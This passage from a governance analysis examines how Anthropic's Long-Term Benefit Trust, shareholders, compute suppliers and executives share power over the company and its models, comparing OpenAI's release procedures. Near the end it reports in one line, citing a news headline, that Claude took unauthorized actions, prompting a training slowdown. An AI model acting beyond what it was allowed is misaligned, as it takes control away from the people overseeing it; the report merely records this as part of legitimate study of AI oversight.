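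| 3 | All three Trust directors for, three others against | Stays, because a 3 to 3 tie is not a majority |
| 3 | All three Trust directors and one other for, two against | Dismissed, 4 to 2 |
| 3 | All three Trust directors for, two against, chief executive absent | Dismissed, 3 to 2 |
| 3 | Only the three Trust directors attend | No quorum, so no valid vote |

When every board seat is filled, the Trust's four directors can dismiss the chief executive without any other director's support, but only if all four vote to do so. If each were 80% likely to vote for dismissal and decided independently, all four would do so only about 41% of the time. In practice they would talk to each other first, which could raise or lower the odds.

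With one of their seats empty, the Trust's directors need another director to vote with them or be absent. Before the listing, the fourth vote was most likely to come from the investors' director. The founders now elect that director too, so a vacancy weakens the Trust more than it used to.

The chief executive can keep the job without voting. A director who attends but abstains still counts as present, so with six directors present, three votes for removal would not be enough. The chief executive would lower the number required only by leaving the meeting.

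The directors also could not dismiss Amodei in writing, as OpenAI's board did with Altman, because written action requires every director's consent by default. They would have to call a meeting, and Amodei, as a director, would be entitled to notice and a chance to speak. Those requirements would have addressed one of the WilmerHale review's main complaints about OpenAI's board. The notice would also give a chief executive who suspected the meeting's purpose time to rally the staff.

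The chief executive's tie-break under the old charter would probably not have applied to a motion to dismiss the chief executive, though the motion would have failed anyway. A footnote in loops limits the tie-break to matters in which the chief executive had no conflict of interest, and a vote on one's own dismissal is a clear conflict.

The tie-break mattered more when the Trust's directors wanted to stop something, because blocking a proposal takes fewer votes than passing one. If management proposes a merger and the board splits 3 to 3, the merger fails. Under the old charter, though, the chief executive could break the tie and approve it, unless there was a conflict of interest. With a seat empty, the Trust's three directors could therefore be unable either to dismiss the chief executive or to block management's plans.

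It isn't clear that the tie-break rule survived the listing. In early October, loops expected Anthropic to replace its charter again as the offering closed, and the governance summary at the front of the November prospectus doesn't mention a tie-break. A full board of seven would seldom need a tie-break.

If the board is divided or incomplete, the trustees can fill an empty seat, or remove a Trust director who won't act and elect someone who will. An employee vote might hinder the replacement, and the trustees would need time and a suitable candidate, but the other directors have no right to dismiss the Trust's directors in the meantime.

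If the motion to dismiss Amodei as chief executive passed, he would still be a director, because the founders elect that seat, and one of the seven people who control Class F. He would sit in on the search for his successor, whereas Altman lost his OpenAI board seat along with his job. The founders fill only three seats, so they could not reinstate Amodei by electing new directors. They would have to persuade the Trust or the directors it elected, or get rid of the Trust.

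### Who can end the Trust

Shareholders can change the Trust without the trustees' consent, a failsafe that Morley and colleagues describe, but the terms of this power have changed over time. The 2023 announcement said the required majority would rise as the Trust gained seats, because the company would have learned more by then and the stakes would be higher.

Until November 2025, one way to override the Trust required 75% of the voting power, excluding non-voting preferred stock and the Trust's own Class T stock. Another required separate majorities of the founders' stock and the preferred stock. The charter that Anthropic adopted in September 2026 contained no such override and allowed Class T to become ordinary stock only if the Trust agreed. This led loops to conclude that any power to dissolve the Trust had to be in the trust agreement, which was still private at the time.

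The threshold is now reportedly 85%. What that means depends on which votes count towards it.

If it means 85% of all voting power, outside investors cannot reach it, because all Class A stockholders together have at most 49.9%. The founders cannot reach it alone either. Class F gives them 50.1%, so they need another 34.9 points, or about 70% of the Class A vote. By the share counts above, they own at least a tenth of the Class A stock, worth about 5 points of the total, so they would need roughly two thirds of the other Class A votes. Amodei can contribute a few more, since Rijo found that two charities have given the chief executive an irrevocable right to vote their shares.

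A two-thirds vote is hard to win in normal times. Shareholders who don't vote would probably count against the founders, because thresholds like this usually apply to all outstanding stock. But suppose the Trust's directors dismissed a founder to stop a profitable release, and a week later the share price had dropped by a fifth and large investors were looking for somebody to blame. If four founders then offered to end the Trust and restore the old management, they might not find it hard to win two thirds of the remaining votes.

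If the 85% excludes Class F, as the earlier rule excluded Class T, the founders lose their built-in half of the vote. Outside investors could then end the Trust without them, but only if the founders held less than 15% of the Class A stock. The founders' actual share may be close to 15%, because Class N shares don't count. If a third of all Anthropic's shares were Class N, the founders would own about 15% of Class A and could just about block the change.

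If the founders split, the result is much the same as leaving Class F out. The single Class F share would follow the Class A vote, so if 85% of Class A voted to end the Trust, 85% of the total vote would too. Some founders would probably vote their own Class A shares for the change, making the required majority easier to reach.

On the first and most natural reading, the listing made the Trust safer from investors and more dependent on the founders. Fried and Reiter expect the termination power to restrain the trustees even when nobody uses it. If so, the trustees now have to worry mainly about how the founders will react, and about how investors will react only if the founders have turned against them. Even an activist fund that bought every share on the market could not remove a trustee while four founders objected.

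The founders have their own reasons to keep the Trust. They created it, and their reputation and much of the company's appeal to researchers depend on it. Four of the seven would have to vote publicly to abolish a safeguard they had spent years defending. Some of them might side with the trustees against a colleague.

Class F will end once five of the seven founders have left. According to KSL, Anthropic's board will then divide into three groups of similar size, each serving three-year terms. A hostile buyer would have to win elections over several years to take every seat that shareholders control, and the Trust would still elect the majority of the board. Mowshowitz expects the Trust to run Anthropic at that stage. An 85% vote of the Class A stock could still end the Trust, but the founders would no longer have special shares they could use to lead or resist the attempt.

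Anthropic has also planned for the loss of the Class T stock. KSL reports that if the stock passed to someone with no commitment to the mission, the directors would still have to follow the charter's public benefit provisions. But because those provisions leave directors so much discretion, they probably wouldn't constrain a new owner much.

### Notice and advice

The power to block major decisions that Bilanz attributed to the Trust is only indirect. According to loops, the pre-listing charter required Anthropic to notify the Trust before taking certain actions, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model or a majority of the company's shares. The Trust could not forbid these actions, but the notice gave the trustees time to talk to their directors, who could try to vote the plan down.

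Advance notice is valuable because once Anthropic had given the weights of a powerful model to another company, no board vote could reliably get every copy back. A few weeks' warning would let the trustees replace a hesitant director or fill a vacancy before the decision. But such transfers are rare, and most of what makes a model safe or dangerous doesn't involve one.

Anthropic's safety policy has also called for the company to share its reports on a new model's capabilities and safeguards with the trustees before the model's launch, and the company consults them on changes to the policy. But Anthropic's own staff write those reports, and the procedure does not give the trustees a veto.

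The trustees' most specific known piece of advice was reportedly to limit the release of Mythos, one of Anthropic's most capable models. If management had planned a wide release and changed its mind after hearing from them, this would be the best evidence yet that the Trust influences what happens to a model. But management may have already decided on a limited release, in which case the trustees were agreeing with it. The report of the advice alone doesn't show which happened, but a release plan dated before the conversation would.

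Both the trustees and the company can also easily exaggerate this kind of influence. Trustees want to believe that people listen to them, and a company about to promote its governance to sell shares has reason to agree. The voting rights, however, are in the filings, where anyone can check them without relying on someone's memory of a meeting.

### Turnover among the trustees

By October 2026, only one of the five original trustees, the chair Neil "Buddy" Shah, was still a trustee. Jason Matheny left in December 2023 to avoid conflicts with policy work at the RAND Corporation, a research institute. Paul Christiano left in April 2024 to become head of safety at the US government's AI Safety Institute. Kanika Bahl and Zach Robinson had also left.

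Anthropic (2026) announced in January that Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of California's Supreme Court, was joining the Trust. He served about seven months before taking a job at Anthropic. Two of the four trustees named in the prospectus, Ben Bernanke and Christopher Stubbs, had joined in June and October, and the fifth seat was empty.

Neither Matheny nor Christiano cited a disagreement with Anthropic as a reason for leaving. People whom a company would want as trustees tend to get other offers, and the rule against financial interests gives them little reason to turn those offers down. Turnover still weakens the Trust, because trustees have to judge whether executives are telling them the whole truth. A trustee who joined in October has never seen how last year's risk assessments compared with what later happened, while most of the executives have been at Anthropic since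 the start.

Trustees serve one-year terms, and according to Anthropic they choose their successors "in consultation with Anthropic". This lets managers speak against a candidate who might cause trouble, and outsiders won't know which candidates were dropped. The consultation may still be harmless, since trustees and managers have to work together.

### The critics and what the filings answered

In *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, the best-known early criticism, the researcher Zach Stein-Perlman (2024) complained that Anthropic mostly pointed to the Trust as a reason to believe the company would put safety above profit, while keeping the Trust's terms secret. The company's statements suggested that shareholders could overrule, change or abolish the Trust. Without seeing the Trust agreement, outsiders could not tell how many votes that would take or who had them. Stein-Perlman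 concluded that Anthropic had not shown that the Trust could do anything shareholders disliked.

One reply was that Amazon and Google, the investors people worried about most, held no voting shares and would not count towards a supermajority. The old 75% route excluded non-voting stock, which supports this. But the reply only partly answers the objection, because other investors and the founders did have votes, and the agreement was still secret.

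The October filing addressed the secrecy by attaching documents that, according to Rijo, include the Trust's agreement and the founders' agreement. Two and a half weeks before the filing, loops had asked Anthropic to publish the trust agreement and a separate "Voting Agreement". The Trust seemed to have signed the Voting Agreement, which might have required it to choose directors in certain ways. Such agreements usually end when a company lists its shares, so this one may no longer matter.

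The filings now partly resolve Stein-Perlman's main doubt. The trustees can elect a majority of the board even if every investor objects, and under the most likely reading of the 85% rule, investors cannot abolish the Trust in response unless the founders join them. However, no public account describes the Trust's directors outvoting the founders.

Mowshowitz, writing after the filing, worried instead that the founders will largely run Anthropic for as long as they like. This overstates their legal position, because they fill only three of the seven board seats, and the Trust directors could dismiss any founder from an executive job if all their seats were filled and they voted together. But it is hard to fault as a forecast, because the founders hold the senior posts, have a voice on the nominating committee, and know the technology better than the trustees do, and no attempt to end the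 Trust could succeed without them.

Whether that is a weakness depends on the risk in question. If investors push Anthropic to release dangerous models, seven people who say they care about the danger can outvote them. But the Trust is the only safeguard if the founders themselves misjudge a model or come to like power too much, and it was one director short in the months before the listing.

The trustees' choice for that seat will be better evidence than anything in the prospectus. If they choose someone with a record of opposing chief executives, and the nominating committee accepts that person without calling an employee vote, that would be evidence against Mowshowitz's view. If they choose someone agreeable, or the seat stays empty for a long time, the founders would have little to fear from the board.

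## Can investors and computing suppliers overrule directors without votes?

Amazon and Google together own 28% of Anthropic, but their shares give them no vote on who runs it. Zinner, drawing on the final prospectus, puts Amazon's stake just after the listing at 14.6% and Google's at 13.4%. Both companies also sell Anthropic computing power and have agreed to invest more later. They could try to use either the computing supply or the promised investment against a board whose decisions they disliked.

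### Four kinds of leverage

An outside company can pressure a developer's board by voting, refusing a consent that a contract requires, or withholding future funding or computing capacity.

| Leverage | What triggers it | How fast it works | What it costs the party using it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Votes | A shareholder meeting, or a decision that needs shareholders' approval | Weeks to a year | Little, beyond the effort of persuading other shareholders |
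| Contractual consent | The developer wants to do something the contract restricts | At once if the developer complies, months or years if the two sides go to court | Legal fees and goodwill |
| Future money | The developer asks for the next instalment or misses a target | Only once the developer runs short of cash | The chance to own more of the company |
| Computing capacity | A default, the end of a contract, or a supplier willing to break one | Within hours, unless the contract requires notice | Lost revenue, a fall in the value of any shares it holds, and perhaps damages |

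Votes matter little for Anthropic's suppliers because their stock generally has none until an outsider buys it. Rijo also found that Anthropic's contracts cap Amazon's stake at 12%. Amazon now owns more than that, so the cap must exclude some of its shares or have changed before the listing.

A consent right lets its holder block certain plans, but the holder can't use it to make the developer act. Withholding money works only if the developer needs it. Withholding computing capacity has the most direct effect on the models, but a supplier that did so without a contractual reason would be breaking its contract.

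### Microsoft's changing terms with OpenAI

In 2023 Microsoft had leverage over OpenAI but no votes. Verdict reports that it invested $1 billion in 2019 and announced another $10 billion in January 2023. Its total commitment was $13 billion. *OpenAI撑起微软七成AI收入，合作背后竞争升温* (陆, 2026), a Chinese business news report, cites Microsoft filings showing that it had paid $11.9 billion of this by 30 June 2026. Microsoft therefore still had at least $1.1 billion to withhold during the November 2023 crisis.

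OpenAI had some contractual leverage of its own. Microsoft's licence excluded artificial general intelligence (AGI), and OpenAI alone could decide when it had built AGI. Fortune (2025) describes this as a possible way to end or change Microsoft's rights. A board that declared AGI in 2023 would probably have had to defend the claim in court. But Microsoft reportedly worried about a premature declaration, so the power had some value even though OpenAI never used it.

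In July 2024 Microsoft gave up the observer seat it had gained after the crisis, while competition authorities in several countries were examining its ties to OpenAI. It kept its licence, its cloud business with OpenAI and its claim on the profits.

OpenAI and Microsoft have since rewritten their contract twice. OpenAI (2025) announced new terms when it restructured in October 2025, and Microsoft announced further changes in April 2026.

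| | November 2023 | From October 2025 | From April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stake | A capped share of profits | About 27% of the commercial company | Still a major shareholder |
| Technology licence | Everything except AGI | Models and products through 2032, including any built after AGI | Models and products through 2032, but no longer exclusive |
| Who decides that AGI has arrived | OpenAI alone | OpenAI, if an independent expert panel agrees | OpenAI's payments no longer depend on it |
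| Cloud | OpenAI's models ran on Microsoft's cloud | OpenAI agreed to buy another $250 billion of Microsoft's Azure cloud services, and Microsoft lost its right of first refusal to supply computing power | OpenAI can use any cloud, though its products normally appear first on Azure |
| Payments to Microsoft | Up to 49% of profits, to a cap | A share of revenue until the panel verifies AGI | A share of revenue through 2030, to a cap |

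Microsoft's 27% stake does not let it choose directors, because the OpenAI Foundation appoints them all. But OpenAI's announcement began with Microsoft's support for the restructuring, so OpenAI evidently needed or badly wanted that support. In the same deal, OpenAI's directors gave up their sole say over whether AGI had been reached, a formal power they might have used against their largest investor.

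In return, OpenAI was now free to develop some products with other companies, sell to American national security customers on any cloud, and release the weights of models that met certain capability criteria. The old contract must have restricted these things or left them in doubt, although OpenAI had already published two models' weights that August. The new permission to release weights is the clearest public sign that an investor without votes had some say over how a developer released its models.

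Microsoft did not always enforce its rights. In February 2026 OpenAI made Amazon the only outside cloud distributor of Frontier, its platform for managing AI agents, and Amazon said it would invest $50 billion in OpenAI. According to Directions on Microsoft (2026), Microsoft hinted that it might dispute the deal but took no legal action. Two months later it gave up its right to object by agreeing that OpenAI could use any cloud. In return, Microsoft no longer had to share its revenue with OpenAI, and it secured payments that do not depend on OpenAI's technical progress.

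### Anthropic's suppliers as shareholders and lenders

When Anthropic went public, seven companies bought $26 billion of its non-voting stock in a private sale: Google, Nvidia, AMD, Broadcom, Micron, Microsoft and TSMC Partners. Five of them already sold Anthropic chips or computing capacity, directly or through partners.

The sale weakened some of these companies' hold over Anthropic. Google had agreed to provide another $20 billion if Anthropic met certain conditions, and AMD had agreed to buy up to $5 billion of stock as Anthropic received and deployed AMD's chips. Google's $10 billion purchase and AMD's $2.5 billion purchase counted towards those commitments. As Zinner explains, Anthropic now has this $12.5 billion in cash and no longer has to meet conditions to get it.

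The remaining money could still influence the board without anyone making a threat. Rijo reports that Google can tie its funding to revenue targets, which Anthropic blacked out in the published contract. If the directors delayed a model by three months to finish testing it and Anthropic missed a target as a result, Google could withhold its next instalment even if no one at Google had an opinion about the model. Directors who knew the target would have a reason to shorten the delay.

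Amazon's funding depends on amounts of computing capacity that Anthropic also blacked out. *Anthropic IPO Preview*, an investor research page that cites Amazon's quarterly report, puts the unused part of the funding at $15 billion in July 2026. The offer expires 30 months after a "liquidity event", so Anthropic can draw on the money until May 2029 if the listing counts as one.

Broadcom is Anthropic's supplier, lender and shareholder. Anthropic has committed $125.2 billion to a five-year lease of TPUs, AI chips that Google and Broadcom developed together, according to KSL's *Exclusive-Broadcom to lend Anthropic up to $42 billion to lease its chips*, a Reuters story. Broadcom has agreed to finance up to $42 billion of this by accepting Anthropic's notes in place of cash rent. Rijo reports that these notes carry 9% interest, or 13% if Anthropic issues them during a "Breach Period". The higher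 rate adds $400 million in annual interest for every $10 billion borrowed.

A default could harm Anthropic far more than the higher rate. Anthropic warned investors that certain failures to pay or perform could make a substantial part of the lease due immediately, and would also limit its use of Broadcom's financing to pay it. It also said that Broadcom's combined roles could create conflicts of interest that affect Anthropic's access to computing power. But at least under the public terms, Broadcom would have no grounds to declare a default if directors cancelled a release and Anthropic kept paying the rent.

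Anthropic's computing commitments may constrain its board more than any supplier's threat. In its October prospectus, Anthropic disclosed at least $475 billion of future cloud purchases, and up to $750 billion including chip leases (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*). It must pay much of this whether or not it uses the capacity, while many of its customers can leave with little or no notice. By the final prospectus, the commitments had reached roughly $900 billion, nearly all for computing and infrastructure.

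Only $70.7 billion of that falls due in the 12 months after 30 September 2026. If the board paused the company's work for 90 days, the company would owe about $17 billion over that period. That is slightly more than Anthropic's third-quarter revenue, so a pause that also drove customers away would be expensive even if every supplier supported it.

### If one supplier stopped

The public contracts don't show how much of Anthropic's current capacity comes from each supplier, so estimating the effect of a cut-off requires assumptions. Kahn reports that in the first half of 2026 Anthropic spent $2.4 billion on serving customers and $9.7 billion on computing and infrastructure for research. If capacity follows spending, about 20% of it serves customers and 80% goes to research.

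The table shows what would happen if one supplier stopped and Anthropic found no new capacity. It assumes that each supplier's chips do the same mix of work, that Anthropic can move research capacity to customers when it needs to, and that customers' needs grow by 45% a quarter. Revenue grew at that rate between the second and third quarters of 2026, based on the figures in *Anthropic's financials are surprisingly strong* (Williams, 2026). The last three rows also assume that customers already need half of all capacity, in case spending is a poor guide to their needs.

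| Capacity lost | Capacity customers need at first | Research capacity left | How long Anthropic could serve everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 20% | 63% of the original | About 10 months |
| 50% | 20% | 38% of the original | About 7 months |
| 70% | 20% | 13% of the original | About 3 months |
| 30% | 50% | 40% of the original | Just under 3 months |
| 50% | 50% | None | No time to spare |
| 70% | 50% | None | It could serve only 60% of demand from the start |

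If customers needed 20% of its computing capacity at first, a company growing this fast would outgrow that capacity in about 13 months even without a cut-off, or in about seven months if it lost half. Research would suffer much sooner, because the loss would immediately leave the company with less than two fifths of its former research capacity. A supplier could therefore delay the next model long before it could take the current one away from customers.

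Other suppliers would fill some of the gap. If they could add 5 units a month for every 100 that Anthropic had before the cut-off, they would replace a 50% loss in ten months. Anthropic could then serve all its customers for more than 14 months in the case where they needed 20% at first. But other developers want the same chips, so Anthropic might have to wait longer or pay far more.

Planned capacity gives a rough idea of which rows are realistic. Anthropic has announced agreements for up to five gigawatts of new capacity from Amazon, five from Google and Broadcom, and an unstated amount from SpaceX. Google and Broadcom count as one source because the same chips, TPUs, depend on both companies. If all the capacity arrives, neither Amazon nor the Google and Broadcom partnership would provide more than about half of it. According to inter.capital, an investor page, Amazon's contract runs for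 ten years from 2026, the Google and Broadcom agreement covers 2027 to 2031, and SpaceX's ends in May 2029. Until the new TPUs arrive, Anthropic may therefore depend on Amazon more than the totals suggest.

Moving the work would also take time. Anthropic trains and runs Claude on Amazon's Trainium chips, Google's TPUs and Nvidia's graphics processors, so its engineers would not have to start from scratch. But some programs would run badly on the remaining chips, and customers who buy Claude through the lost supplier's cloud would need another way to reach it. A sudden cut-off could cause days or weeks of outages even in the most favourable rows.

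A developer with one dominant supplier would be much worse off. OpenAI was close to that position with Microsoft in 2023, but it has since arranged capacity from Google and Amazon as well. Anthropic plans to build its own data centres, according to *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026). These would protect it if a cloud company cut off its access to servers, though it would still have to buy or lease the chips for them.

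### What a cut-off would cost the supplier

*Bigger than Bing or Xbox* (Bishop, 2026) reports that OpenAI provided $10 billion of Microsoft's revenue in the quarter that ended in September 2026, about 11% of the total and more than Microsoft made from Xbox. 陆 estimates that OpenAI accounted for perhaps 70% of Microsoft's AI revenue over the previous financial year. If Microsoft cut OpenAI off, it would lose this revenue and damage its stake in the company, which was worth about $135 billion in October 2025. It could sell the freed capacity to others while chips were scarce, but it would struggle to replace a customer of that size quickly.

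Anthropic's suppliers have similar reasons for restraint. Google's stake was worth roughly $200 billion at the offer price, so if cutting off Anthropic's computing lowered the share price by a tenth, Google would lose about $20 billion. Amazon reported $53.4 billion of pre-tax non-operating income in one quarter of 2026, most of it from the rising value of its Anthropic investment. Anthropic has also promised to spend at least $100 billion on Amazon's cloud technology over ten years.

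Broadcom has also taken on some of the risk that Anthropic will fail. In October 2026 banks and the investment firm Blackstone set up a $63 billion vehicle to buy Broadcom equipment and lease it to Anthropic. According to Broadcom's *Bank of America, Blackstone, Citi and Morgan Stanley Announce Landmark $63 Billion* (2026), Broadcom promised to support the equipment's resale value, up to the amount of the senior debt. Epoch AI, a research group, says Broadcom and Google have agreed to absorb part of the losses if Anthropic or the data centre company Fluidstack stops paying. Either supplier might therefore have to pay some of Anthropic's debts if it drove Anthropic into default.

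These costs would deter some suppliers less than others. Google, Microsoft and SpaceXAI build competing models, so they might win back some of the lost money by taking Anthropic's customers. A supplier could also deliver new chips late or give another customer priority. That would cost it less than a cut-off, and the board might struggle to prove that it was deliberate.

The listing also weakened threats to withhold money. Mowshowitz counted $131 billion before the listing, and Anthropic expected to keep about $117 billion from the sale. Together, less whatever Anthropic has spent since, these sums would cover about three and a half years of commitments at the current rate, even with no revenue. The annual bill will rise, though, and cash can't immediately replace missing chips.

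### Stopping a developer and directing its models

A supplier can stop a training run by turning off its servers, but it cannot decide what the model learns in the next run. Suppose a cloud company wants a developer to remove a safeguard that makes its model refuse certain requests. The cloud company would have to threaten to cut off the developer's servers and persuade the board that it would accept the losses from doing so. Even if the board gave in, the developer's staff would make the change, and the cloud company might not know how thoroughly they had done it. It could much more easily check whether the developer had met a demand to release the model on its cloud first.

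Suppliers can overrule directors most easily when they want something simple, such as refusing more computing capacity or making a decision so expensive that the board reverses it. They have less power over a decision to hold a model back, because a developer that has stopped working on a model needs fewer chips for it. The pressure against such a decision comes mainly from fixed bills and missed revenue targets. Zinner notes that the contracts do not show that any supplier has used its rights to pressure Anthropic.

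Microsoft's licence gives it more direct power, because it can use OpenAI's models itself. eWeek's *Nadella Says Microsoft Will 'Exploit' Its New OpenAI Deal* reports that Satya Nadella plans to "fully exploit" this access through 2032. Under the October 2025 terms, Microsoft's rights covered model weights and the code for fine-tuning (further training to change how a model behaves). Its separate research rights, due to end by 2030, also covered models that OpenAI meant only for internal use.

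If OpenAI's safety committee withdrew a model because criminals were using it to hack hospitals, OpenAI's staff could remove it from ChatGPT. Microsoft might still be able to offer it in its own products, unless an unpublished contract term requires Microsoft to follow OpenAI's decision. The October announcement mentioned "appropriate safety guardrails" for models built after AGI but did not explain who would set them.

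Microsoft could not use its licence to change the copy of a model that OpenAI runs, but OpenAI's directors can't be sure of stopping a model everywhere once another company has the right to run it. Rijo and Zinner mention no similar licence for Amazon or Google in their accounts of Anthropic's contracts, though Anthropic blacked out large parts of the commercial agreements.

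## Who decides on the training, release and internal use of a model?

At both OpenAI and Anthropic, executives decide whether to train, use and release a model, and directors mostly review those decisions afterwards. Even when no outside company has a licence to the model, directors can block a decision only if they hear about it in time.

### From test results to release at OpenAI

Suppose OpenAI wants to release a model that might help a beginner make a known biological weapon. Under its Preparedness Framework, staff first run automated tests with pass marks chosen in advance. They send the results to the Safety Advisory Group, a panel of OpenAI leaders, which can ask for slower checks such as laboratory studies. If the panel concludes that the model has reached the "High" threshold for dangerous capabilities, staff write a second report on the safeguards, and the panel judges whether the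 safeguards reduce the risk enough. The panel then sends its recommendation to Sam Altman, or someone he designates, who makes the final decision.

The panel has little independence from OpenAI's leadership, which appoints its members and chair for one-year terms, can make decisions without it, and can accept whatever risk remains after the safeguards. A member who kept advising delay could not block a release and might not be reappointed.

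Directors are the last to get involved, through the board's Safety and Security Committee, which can demand reports and review decisions, and through the board itself, which can reverse those decisions. OpenAI announced in 2024 that the committee could delay releases over safety concerns and had already reviewed the test results for its o1 model. The committee's power to halt a release now also rests on the company's memorandum with California's attorney general. Zico Kolter, the computer scientist who chairs the committee, sits only on the Foundation's board, as Stokel-Walker notes. In 2025 Kolter declined to tell the Associated Press whether the committee had ever stopped or changed a release, citing confidentiality.

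The framework doesn't require the committee's approval, so a release goes ahead if the committee does nothing. If Altman approves a launch on Monday for Thursday, the committee has three days to object, but only if someone has told it about the decision. The committee can still act after the launch, but by then customers depend on the model, and if OpenAI has published the weights, nobody can recall them.

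The halt power covers releases, but a model can do harm before release. The framework applies to some AI agents that OpenAI uses only internally, if they substantially advance what such systems can do. It also commits the company to halt development of a model that reaches the higher "Critical" threshold until it has worked out adequate safeguards. If executives misjudged either case, the directors would have to rely on the board's general power to reverse decisions.

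European law adds another board. Under OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, the directors of its Irish subsidiary oversee the most serious risks for EU purposes. A parent company normally appoints its subsidiary's directors, so they are unlikely to stop something it wants.

### Decision first, notice afterwards at Anthropic

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect in July, gives the decision to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer. Staff experts write a Risk Report on the company's public models and its more dangerous internal ones. The two officers then make "the ultimate determination" on whether the report is adequate and on any development or release plans that depend on it. After approving the report, they promptly send it to the board and the Trust, along with their decision and colleagues' criticisms.

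Earlier versions of Anthropic's policy called for the trustees to see such reports before a launch. Under the current version, the trustees may still see them in time, but Anthropic doesn't have to wait for their reaction. Anthropic also publishes Risk Reports only every three to six months, so it makes many decisions between reports.

Suppose one report comes out on 1 March and the next is due on 1 August. In April Anthropic starts using a new model for large-scale research without human supervision, and on 1 May it concludes that the model is significantly riskier than any it has reported on. It then has until 31 May to publish an analysis. The trustees might learn of the risk sooner through regular briefings, but the model could be in use for almost two months before the public did.

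The exception is that the board and the Trust must both approve a decision that rests largely on marginal risk. This is the only point in the procedure where trustees can refuse. But the staff who write the report and the two executives who approve it largely determine how much the report relies on comparisons with rivals' models. If they conclude that the model is safe enough regardless of its rivals, they don't need anyone else's approval.

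| Decision | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Keep developing a dangerous model | The chief executive or a delegate decides, and the board can reverse the decision | The chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer decide, then tell the board and Trust |
| Use a model only inside the company | The same people decide, and the framework covers agents that substantially advance the frontier | The same two people decide, and the company publishes an analysis if it judges the model significantly riskier |
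| Release a model | The chief executive or a delegate decides, and the Safety and Security Committee can halt it | The same two people decide, and the board can intervene only under its general powers |
| Accept more risk because rivals already pose it | The chief executive or a delegate decides, and the company must announce it | The board and Trust must both approve |
| Change the safety policy | The chief executive or a delegate decides on the panel's advice | The board approves, after consulting the Trust |

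OpenAI's directors have clearer power over a finished model than Anthropic's directors and trustees, who have more say over the rules. GovAI suggested that Anthropic could require board approval before deploying models above a certain capability level, and thought this would have relatively few drawbacks. This requirement would also prevent executives from framing the risk in a way that avoids a board vote.

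### The pause commitment and the November delay

The board did have to vote on the most controversial change to Anthropic's policy. Earlier versions committed the company not to train or deploy models that could cause a catastrophe unless it had adequate safeguards. Anthropic removed this commitment in February 2026, arguing that if one careful developer paused while others continued, the least careful would set the pace of development.

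GovAI had already doubted that Anthropic would ever pause, partly because the old policy let Anthropic relax its safeguards if a competitor was about to reach the same threshold without equivalent safeguards. But GovAI thought that dropping the commitment to pause made Anthropic more likely to deploy models with unacceptable risks, since breaking a public promise would have been embarrassing.

If Anthropic followed its own rules, its directors approved the change after the company had consulted the Trust. A formal right therefore affected the policy, but the directors used it to loosen a constraint on the company. The Trust's appointees did not yet have a majority, so they could at most have tied the vote if all of them had objected. The chief executive could probably have broken the tie. Anthropic's record of policy changes doesn't mention what the trustees advised.

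The Trust gained its majority on 14 April and further powers over information on 29 April. From then on, according to Anthropic's list of updates (Anthropic, 2026), the trustees could request an outside review of a Risk Report, had to approve the reviewers, and were entitled to regular briefings. The timing could be a coincidence. If the trustees asked for these powers and management resisted until the board changed, it would be a rare example of board seats changing how the company oversees its models. Dated drafts of the amendment would show whether that happened.

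Amodei (2026) announced the November delay in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. Anthropic, by contrast, had put off its next model's *pretraining*, the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. It would wait at least six weeks, until January, while it improved its security and the model's alignment, meaning how reliably the model behaves as people intend. Amodei wrote that no incident had prompted the delay. Anthropic also stopped releasing new frontier models to the general public until it had better filters against misuse. As an experiment, it would wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research into more capable AI.

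Amodei said "we" made the decision and did not mention the board or the Trust. Under the policy, the two executives needed no one's approval to slow down. Directors or trustees may have urged the delay in private, but because the chief executive publicly championed it, the delay is weak evidence that they could have imposed one.

Anthropic's postponement of a major training run is evidence about the company's freedom to act. It delayed the run despite huge computing commitments, and its shares rose on the news, according to *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026). Investors evidently don't punish every delay, though this one may have been too small to worry them. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial", because leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. But smaller-scale research continued, and *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace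 the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) estimates that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days.

Staff may have had more influence than directors. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) describes an earlier slowdown in which Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work. Each team had to meet security criteria before returning to its previous work. In the same announcement, quoted by Fortune (2026), Anthropic acknowledged that some senior leaders and many employees had signed a letter calling for developers to coordinate on a slower pace. At least in this case, many staff publicly asked for more caution, whereas *Amoral Drift* predicted that staff with shares would side with investors against it.

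### What OpenAI's directors learned late

Directors can't object to a launch beforehand if they don't know about it. In a 2024 podcast interview, Helen Toner said that OpenAI's board learned of ChatGPT's November 2022 launch from Twitter. Bret Taylor and Larry Summers, who joined the board after Altman's return, replied in The Economist, rejecting her account of events at OpenAI and describing ChatGPT as a research project built on a model that had already been available for more than eight months.

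Their reply explains why executives might have thought the launch too minor to report, but it doesn't show that they reported it. Although the model was old, ChatGPT turned a research laboratory into a consumer business within weeks, and most boards would want to know about that. Under the current Preparedness Framework, a significant change in how OpenAI offers an existing model can trigger a new assessment. The Safety Advisory Group settles unclear cases, so people appointed by the executives would still decide whether a launch like ChatGPT's needed a new assessment.

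The former directors also complained about safety reviews. Keach Hagey (2025), in *The Secrets and Misdirection Behind Sam Altman's Firing From OpenAI*, reports that Altman told them an internal safety panel had approved three changes to the GPT-4 model. Toner asked for the paperwork and found that the panel had approved only one. Around the same time, Microsoft tested GPT-4 in India without the panel's approval. The outside directors learned of the test when an employee stopped one of them in a hallway after a six-hour board meeting. Neither Altman nor Greg Brockman had mentioned it during the meeting.

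Altman has denied trying to deceive the board, and OpenAI points to the WilmerHale review. But the review's finding on product safety was about the directors' motives, so it doesn't settle whether they received accurate information.

In both incidents, directors learned the truth from sources other than the chief executive, once by asking for documents and once by luck. Both companies have since made it easier for directors to find out about problems. OpenAI's committee can require reports from management. Anthropic's board receives quarterly updates on suspected breaches of the safety policy, and at least one director must be among those who can receive complaints about the Responsible Scaling Officer. Anthropic also gives unredacted Risk Reports to at least 200 employees, any of whom might notice omissions.

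### Outside assessors

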